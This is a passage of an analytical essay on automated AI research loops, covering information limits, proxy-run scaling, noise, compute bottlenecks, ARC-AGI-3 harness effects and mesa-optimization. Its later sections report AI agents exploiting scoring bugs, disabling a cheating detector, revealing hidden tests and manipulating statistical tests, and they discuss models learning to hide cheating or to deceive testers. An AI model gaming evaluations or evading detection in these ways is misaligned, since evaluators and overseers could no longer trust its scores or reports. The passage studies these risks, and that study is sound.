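Even one bit per run is optimistic, because a decision carries a full bit on average only when both outcomes are equally likely. AIDE² accepted 7 of 99 rewrites. At that rate, an acceptance carries log₂(99/7), or 3.8 bits, and a rejection carries log₂(99/92), or about 0.1. All 99 decisions together carry about 36 bits, and the run took eight days.

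Gradient descent gets one number per weight at every step, or 90 million numbers for the smallest model in the table. Those numbers cannot contain more information than the training examples used to compute them. In Prime Intellect's contest, which used a model of similar size, the target loss is equivalent to about 4.7 bits per token. At that loss, 1.8 billion tokens contain about a gigabyte of information that the model failed to predict, though much of it is noise that no model could use. The outer loop gets a single bit from the same run.

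Byrnes used a similar comparison to argue that a slow outer loop can only tune settings. He estimated that the loop would get "only dozens of bits" if each candidate took weeks or months to learn, whereas training AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, used many gigabytes.

The 36 bits from AIDE² are in his range, yet the loop rewrote whole parts of an agent. One reason is that it had more information than a score. A log may show that the loss blew up at step 400, that two tasks out of ten got worse, or which line of code crashed. In AIDE²'s outer loop, an agent examined the files from each evaluation over several steps before the next proposal.

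The proposer's prior knowledge matters even more, because it reduces the bits the search has to supply. Selecting a change that the proposer would write with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. If a language model writes a useful change one time in a thousand, selecting it takes about ten bits, however long the code is. So Byrnes's estimate of what selection can contribute seems about right, but his conclusion holds only if the proposer knows little or the search needs ideas that the language model would almost never write.

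### When small runs mislead

Most searches save money by scoring candidates on proxy runs, small training runs that stand in for full-size ones. This works if the ranking of the designs stays the same as they grow, but it can easily change. Consider the part of a model's loss that better training could remove. In language models, this typically falls as a power of the computing used. Suppose that for designs A and B it is

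- A: (C/10^18)^−0.05
- B: 1.1 × (C/10^18)^−0.06

where C is the computing in FLOP. At 10^18 FLOP, B is 10 percent worse than A. At 10^22 the two are nearly equal, and at 10^26 B is more than 8 percent better. A search that ranked designs on the smallest runs would discard B, and so would a careful engineer with no access to bigger ones.

In 2022, Yi Tay and colleagues at Google compared ten architectures over a wide range of sizes and found that the best one depended on the size. The ordinary transformer was not the best at every size, but it improved most reliably as it grew.

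Improvements can also fail to transfer even when model size stays the same. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues, also at Google, rebuilt dozens of published modifications to the transformer in one codebase. Most made no meaningful difference. Many of those that helped were minor changes or had originated in that same codebase, so some published gains probably depended on details of the original code or tasks.

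Transfer is much better understood for hyperparameters. Each unit in a layer adds up contributions from all the units in the layer below. If that layer is twice as wide, a training step changes twice as many contributions, and because the changes tend to be in the same direction, the unit's output changes about twice as much. A step size that suited the narrow network may then be too large. With Adam, the usual remedy is to halve the step size for those weights whenever the width doubles. In 2022 Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues worked out a full set of rules of this kind. They tuned a model with 40 million weights and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion, which outperformed the published version of GPT-3 at that size. The tuning took 7 percent as much compute as training the large model once. But these rules only cover widening a known design, and there is no comparable theory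 for a new kind of part.

The most important architectural change of the past decade would have been easy to underrate in small runs. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested well-known innovations at small scale and could account for only a small part of the efficiency gains that earlier studies had estimated. The switch from LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, to transformers made the largest contribution, and its benefit grew with the amount of computing. According to Cunningham and colleagues' account of the results, better algorithms reduced the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the frontier. Over ten years, those rates compound to factors of about 58 and 9,500.

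The 2026 evidence from automated research covers only small increases in scale. The blog post *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that Karpathy's autoresearch made roughly 700 attempts to find its 20 or so improvements, and that these held up on a model twice as deep. That is encouraging, but the first and last rows of the table differ by a factor of 10,000 in weights. Prime Intellect's researchers say they have no strong conviction that methods from their contest would scale or that anyone would use them in real training.

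A funnel, like the one that produced Lion, is a sensible compromise. With a third of the budget at each size, the loop could make about 330 million small runs, 33,000 medium ones and three large ones. However, a funnel can't recover a design like B once the first stage has rejected it, so the people running the search might want to promote some candidates that improve quickly with size, even if their scores are poor.

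### Lucky winners

Two training runs of the same design rarely get the same score. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and a new design is on average 0.5 points better than the old one. With one run each, the new design scores higher only about 64 percent of the time.

More runs help, but slowly, because the uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. A common standard is to accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of noticing a real difference. The number of runs per design is then

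n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1/0.5)² ≈ 63

or 126 runs to compare two designs. At 10^26 FLOP each, that one comparison would cost more than twelve times the whole budget. An improvement of 0.25 points would take four times as many runs.

The loss on held-back text is often much less noisy than this. Prime Intellect's contest set a target of 3.28 but accepted a claim only if eight runs averaged below 3.27859, so that a claim would pass by luck alone about one time in a thousand. These figures imply that a single run varies by about 0.0013, or 0.04 percent. Agents could therefore detect quite small improvements, at least in the loss.

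They could also compare two designs in fewer runs by giving both the same random seed, which fixes the starting weights and other random choices. Some of the luck then affects both designs equally and cancels out. In the example above, a correlation of 0.9 between the paired scores would reduce the 63 runs to about seven. In 42 of roughly 100 runs, Prime Intellect's agents discovered that repeating a recipe with the same seed gave slightly different results, and that this variation was much smaller than the variation between seeds. Several of the agents rebuilt their testing around this finding.

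The highest score also tends to overstate how good the winning design is, and the error grows as the search tries more designs. If 100 designs are equally good and each gets one noisy score, the best score will on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the truth. With 100,000 equally good designs, it will be about 4.4 standard deviations above.

When designs do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose their true quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the noise still has a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring of 100 designs will appear to be about 2.8 points above average, but its expected real advantage is only 0.56 points, a fifth of that, because true quality accounts for a fifth of the total variance (0.25/1.25). Running the winner again gives a fair estimate of its quality, because the new score wasn't used to choose it.

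In a search with many steps, an inflated score can do lasting damage. If a weak rewrite in AIDE² gets a lucky grade, later rewrites have to build on it and beat a grade it didn't deserve. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that a single noisy comparison can derail the search. They found it prohibitively expensive to do the extra runs needed to settle whether their improved agent was better at running the outer loop.

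Agents can also exploit noise. In earlier experiments by Prime Intellect, some models passed the statistical test by manipulating the number of samples. If a test has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, an agent that repeats it 20 times has about a 64 percent chance of passing at least once by luck. The later contest fixed the number of runs and their seeds.

### Can better researchers replace experiments?

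Language models provide more and better proposals, but the search still requires k × c in resources. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much this limits automated research. The question matters most for a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without additional hardware.

The dispute is largely about one number, the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily thinking can replace computing for experiments. A standard formula for research effort is

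F = (½K^r + ½L^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

where K is computing for experiments and L is the labour of people and AI systems. Start with both at 1 and increase L to 100. If σ = 2, effort rises about 30-fold. If σ = ½, it doesn't quite double, and no amount of further labour would take it past 2.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024, so they looked at how strongly the companies shifted towards it. Their first model gave σ = 2.58, which means labour and computing replace each other easily. For their second model, they assumed researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models, which become more expensive as those models grow. This gave σ = −0.10, which is an impossible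 value but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

Neither number deserves much weight. The data consist of 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. They admit that this in effect holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, so the second model estimates the effect of a quantity that never changes in the data. The ratio may also be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and experiments used the other 90, though the two sources may classify runs differently.

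Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the need for experiments one of the strongest objections to such an explosion but finds it unconvincing. One argument for this view is that the ratio of computing to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. This counts against a very low σ in the simple model. The argument is weaker if the scarce input is frontier-sized experiments, because their number has probably changed much less. Better researchers can also ease the bottleneck by choosing experiments more carefully and learning more from small ones.

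Prime Intellect's contest gives some direct support for that last point. When its researchers compared the models after equal numbers of experiments, the ranking was almost the same as after equal time, so the stronger models gained more from each experiment. But returns diminished quickly even in the best run, in which Claude Fable 5 removed 280 training steps on the first day and 284 over roughly the next seven and a half days.

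METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, compared how much improvement people and agents achieved for the money spent in a related contest to speed up the training of a small language model. People's work cost very roughly $2,500 for each further 1 percent improvement. Agents found their first improvements cheaply, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, their progress roughly levelled off in the low thousands of dollars per run, including GPUs. More computing for experiments did not help much either, which suggests that the agents were short of ideas. The Decoder notes as a limitation that the study tested agents working alone, while most researchers use them as tools.

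Cunningham and colleagues also ask what would be enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or hardware. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

- the return to research, which they put at about 1, since research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year
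- the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the index, which is unknown
- the points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises, about 6.5 for each factor of e (about 2.7)

The product must exceed 1, so each point must add more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, to research effort. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive after a rise of about 16 points. That is a gain of 9 percent per point, because 1.09^16 is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, so the true gain is probably even further below the threshold. But they expect the gain per point to be increasing, although a shortage of computing for experiments would reduce it.

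Gundlach's results suggest another limit. If the best new algorithms help only in large runs, automated researchers with fixed hardware would eventually find improvements they could not use. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they kept getting more computing. With a fixed supply, they might look for different ones. There is some evidence for this. Cunningham and colleagues say better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a factor of about 2.5 a year on a small model, as fast as Gundlach's estimate for the frontier, although training time and FLOP are different measures.

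In a METR note (2026), two members of Cunningham's team write that the evidence for any one bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a newer theoretical paper, models how AI labour replaces human labour in research, but it doesn't settle the matter because it deliberately leaves out limits on computing for training and experiments.

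For an outer loop, the most useful quantity in this literature may be what Whitfill and Wu call x, the number of full-size experiments that small runs can replace using the compute of one. If runs a thousandth of the size predicted full-size results perfectly, x would be 1,000, and 10^27 FLOP would be enough to test 10,000 designs as reliably as full-size runs could test ten. Researchers can often use small runs to predict a known design's loss on text, but they have no comparable method for predicting how well a new design will learn an unfamiliar job.

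## Judging what the search returns

Even if the winning design has an excellent score, the people who ran the search still have to find out whether the system is general or merely good at the tasks used to select it. Running it again on the same tasks removes the luck from its score but can't show whether it is general.

### How unfamiliar is the test?

A system can meet something new in several senses:

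- *New data* for a familiar task, such as handwritten digits that played no part in training. Success shows that the system did not just memorise its examples.
- *New tasks of a known kind*, such as an unseen XLand game for an agent trained on other XLand games. Success shows that the system has a method that works across a family of tasks.
- *New kinds of task*, unlike anything used in training or selection. This is the evidence that matters most for general-purpose AI.

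The same test can belong in different places on this list for different systems, because its novelty depends on what each system has encountered before. A test can also lose its novelty without anyone leaking the questions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run tests based on his puzzles, describes how this happens in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A developer asks a model to invent puzzles like the public ones, solve them and check the solutions, then trains it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, little in the secret ones is new to the model.

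The foundation believes that something like this happened to its first two tests, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the puzzles as grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours in the prompt. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is ARC's colour code. This is good evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC material, but it doesn't show how much of the score came from that exposure.

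Tests of new kinds of task are also scarce. Suppose a system passes tests of ten kinds of task, and those ten are a fair sample of all the kinds that matter. We can then be 95 percent confident that the system can handle at least 74 percent of the kinds that matter (0.74^10 is about 0.05). Testing it on a thousand more tasks of the same ten kinds would barely change that figure, and nobody knows how to draw a fair sample of kinds.

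### Games without instructions

The foundation's third test, ARC-AGI-3, is the most serious public attempt to measure learning in unfamiliar surroundings. Each of its games appears as a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. It has to experiment to work out the rules and the likely goal, and plan its moves. Every game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

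The designers avoided language, cultural symbols and resemblances to existing games, and checked that the games differed from one another. They would probably count two games as too similar if the shortest program that could play each one were 1,000 lines long and a single 1,000-line program could play both. They also had random players take up to a million steps to confirm that nobody could pass the later levels by luck.

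The score depends on how many levels a system completes and how many actions it uses, compared with people playing for the first time. Later levels count for more. According to *Schema* (2026), the penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so a system that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets about a quarter of the credit for that level. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking between moves doesn't lower the score. There are 25 public games, and the foundation withholds another 110, half for its own tests of models and half for a competition.

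The foundation reports that people can solve all the games and summarises this as a human score of 100 percent, but a typical person would not necessarily get full marks. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public set.

### The same model on the same day

When an interactive reasoning benchmark launched in March 2026, the best AI systems scored 0.26 percent (ARC Prize, 2026). A later revision raised the best launch-era score to 0.50 percent, for Claude Opus 4.6. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was reported to have scored 62.7 percent, and to have achieved a near-perfect score with a custom adapter (Buntz, 2026).

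The difference came from the harness. In the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. In the Provider Adapter harness, OpenAI's software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. Scores on the games that the foundation keeps for its own tests were:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
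|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | not reported |

The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a short news report on results that the foundation released on 4 December.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. The harness used at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew long, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), changing those two settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. The Decoder reports that the foundation replied that a standard setup without company-specific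 settings makes comparisons fair.

The Standard figure is better for comparing models, but the adapter figure is more relevant to what a complete system can do. The harness is part of the design, and OpenAI built these features for its ordinary products rather than for puzzle games. Mixing the two figures is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent in the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent in the standard harness. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra still scored 96.7 percent in the adapter, well above its best result without the adapter. If an outer loop changed the model and the harness together, it could easily attribute a gain to the wrong one.

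Astra's results are impressive in either harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter and at maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. The foundation found that once a frontier model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

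The foundation still declined to call Astra general intelligence. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not be proof, and it notes that the games, unlike most of the world, are deterministic and have fixed rules and goals.

Another reason for caution is that developers had time to prepare for the test. When it appeared in March, it was arguably a new kind of task for every model. By September, developers had had the public games for six months and could have generated thousands like them. Outsiders can't tell how much of this OpenAI did, so Astra's score may be closer to a measure of how well it handles new tasks of a known kind.

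The foundation's competition shows that a system need not be general to do well. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part with 72.56 percent, using software that anyone can run offline. An earlier entry from the same team, which won a prize in June, was a small open language model that played by writing and running Python, according to ARC Prize (2026). The team built both entries for this contest, and neither could do most human work. The competition used different games and conditions, so the 72.56 percent is not directly comparable with Astra's 62.7.

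A higher score also does not necessarily mean a more useful system. The commentator thezvi, in *AI #197*, judged that GPT-6.2 Astra "took steps back on many forms of usefulness", although it was the first model to reach 100 percent. That is one user's impression, but ARC-AGI-3 could not have detected such a change. Three adapter results now fall between 97.5 and 100 percent, so the test can no longer do much to rank designs in that setup. The foundation plans a fourth test for early 2027, on tasks that require inventing new ideas.

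### When cheating raises the score

A search will also find ways to get a high score without doing the task, and a bigger search is more likely to find them. Suppose candidates that work properly score 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and one candidate in 10,000 exploits a bug in the scoring program to get 100. A search that tests 100 candidates has about a 1 percent chance of finding one that exploits the bug, but a search that tests 100,000 will find about ten. The best legitimate candidate in the larger search will score about 72, so the search will almost certainly return one that exploits the bug. Rerunning the winner won't help, because the exploit works every time.

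Adding a program that detects nine in ten exploits would still leave one undetected on average, with a 63 percent chance of leaving at least one. An agent can also disable the detector, as one of the agents that rewrote their own code did.

METR (2026) met this problem in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts:

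| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

None of these treatments shows what Sol could have done within the rules. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that the model would not have solved the tasks properly, which may understate its ability. Counting them as successes gives it credit for finding bugs. Leaving them out removes most of the evidence on several long tasks, where there was already little because only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

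METR does not regard any of the three numbers as robust. It concluded that Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models, but it based this on other benchmarks and the long-term trend. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post, though METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.)

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. It added that it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. The same concern applies to an outer loop that penalises the cheating it detects. If the rate of detected cheating falls, candidates may be cheating less or hiding it better, and the people running the search would need some way to examine the winning candidate's internals to tell which.

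### Speed and understanding

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes expects an algorithm found inside a generic network to run slowly because nobody understands it well enough to speed it up. He starts with two networks that have the same architecture, one trained to predict words and the other to predict pixels. The same source code runs both, so the chip performs nearly the same operations in the same order for each. By contrast, a program that sorts a list and one that splits a sound into frequencies perform very different operations, each suited to its job, because programmers wrote them separately.

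Running those two programs on a simulated Turing machine, a very simple general-purpose computer, would make them perform the same operations. They would still give the right answers, but probably many orders of magnitude more slowly. Byrnes thinks the algorithm inside the network is slowed in a similar way. A compiler able to interpret the weights could find an imitation memory and replace it with the chip's real memory, which in Byrnes's example would speed up that part a billion times. He doesn't expect such a compiler before general AI exists. People who built the same algorithm from parts they understood would therefore have a much faster version.

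For some operations, the extra computation a language model uses is easy to calculate. If the model needs 10^12 FLOP per token, writing out 1,000 numbers in order takes at least 1,000 tokens, or 10^15 FLOP. An ordinary sorting program needs about 10,000 comparisons, a hundred billion times fewer operations.

But a current system can instead write a one-line sorting command, in perhaps 20 tokens, and let a normal processor run it. The foundation saw Astra do this on a larger scale when another research team's harness let it run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to model the patrols, then checked its predictions against the game. So a generic network can write its own specialised parts, which removes much of the penalty Byrnes expected.

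This solves only part of the problem, because the model can hand over only the operations it can recognise and describe. It is also unclear how much of a large network's computation a perfect compiler could speed up. Byrnes also expected that a general system would need many kinds of module, and that a single processing strategy would suit some of them badly. The strongest systems of 2026 are mostly large generic networks with tools attached, which is some evidence against his view, although he could reply that they are not yet AGI.

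Programs that a model writes are also easier to inspect than its weights. Astra's notes in the Standard harness were also readable, written in a compact shorthand for objects, rules and planned moves. The adapter setup scored higher but was harder to check, because it preserved reasoning that the foundation could not see.

### Goals that nobody chose

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues warned that a search may produce what they called a *mesa-optimizer*, a system that itself searches for ways to achieve some internal goal. This concern applies to any search that selects systems by their behaviour. The outer search can check only whether the system behaves well on the test tasks, so it can't distinguish the intended goal from any other that leads to the same behaviour on those tasks.

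A system can be skilled but pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Both "get the coin" and "go right" had earned full reward in training. The agent could still run and jump well, so a test of ability alone would have missed the problem.

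The 2019 paper describes a more worrying possibility, in which a system understands that it is under selection and performs well in order to be chosen, while having a different goal. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about its test environment. A system would need that ability to deceive its testers in this way, but having the ability is not evidence that it is deceiving them.

Hubinger and colleagues expected training to produce mesa-optimizers partly because search is compact. Storing the right move for every chess position would take more space than any computer has, while a program that looks ahead and picks the best outcome is short. If training favours simple solutions, it should favour the short program.

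A 2022 forum post, *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, replies that this uses the wrong kind of simplicity. A short program may take a very long time to run, but a network has a fixed number of layers and a fixed amount of computation for each answer. Considering many options uses computation that could have gone into better rules of thumb. Gradient descent optimises for the best approximate answer within those limits, and the post argues that gradient descent's bias toward short descriptions is too weak to make up for the computation that searching uses. The result may be a large collection of rules of thumb. The post makes exceptions for tasks with no shortcut, such as randomised mazes, and for evolution, whose small genome does favour short descriptions.

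In the comments, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected to the definition of search. People solve hard problems by looking for subproblems and analogies, and rarely compare thousands of options, yet they can pursue almost any goal they are given. If "search" means this kind of general problem-solving, the resources needed to compare options are a weak argument against it. Even according to the post, gradient descent might produce goal-directed behaviour without search, much as a thermostat acts on the gap between the actual and the desired temperature.

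The reply seems right about a single pass through a network, but it is less reassuring about the systems that an outer loop would return. A search over source code that favors short programs would restore the pressure that, according to the post, gradient descent lacks. Systems with a chain of thought or a code interpreter are no longer limited to one pass, and Astra wrote explicit search algorithms and planners for its games. People can at least read the search objective in those programs.

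### The same output from different insides

Akarsh Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley argued in 2025 that two networks can behave identically and still differ in ways that matter later. They used small networks that each draw one picture by taking the coordinates of a point and returning its brightness. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked images they liked and the site bred new ones from them, with no final target. They used gradient descent to train other networks with the same architecture to draw the same pictures.

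The pictures matched almost exactly, but the networks were very different inside. In the Picbreeder network that drew a skull, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made an eye wink. In the trained network, changing a single weight usually distorted several parts of the skull at once. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a *fractured entangled representation*, because it splits one idea, such as the symmetry of a face, into separate pieces and mixes together things that ought to be independent. They suspect that large models have the same problem and that it makes them worse at creative work and at learning new things.

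That is still a conjecture. The experiment covered a few tiny networks that each drew a single image, so it did not measure performance on new data. Unlike the trained networks, the Picbreeder networks started small and grew, had no fixed target, and had people choosing every step, so it is hard to say which difference produced the tidier structure. Large networks trained on varied data may also benefit more from sharing parts between tasks than a network that draws one skull.

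But if the conjecture holds, an outer loop that scores only outputs would rate both skull networks equally, even though one would be a far better starting point for the next round of changes. The loop could partly correct for this by giving tied candidates a related task and counting how many examples each needs to learn it, or by making small random changes to their weights and checking how often they still produce a sensible picture.
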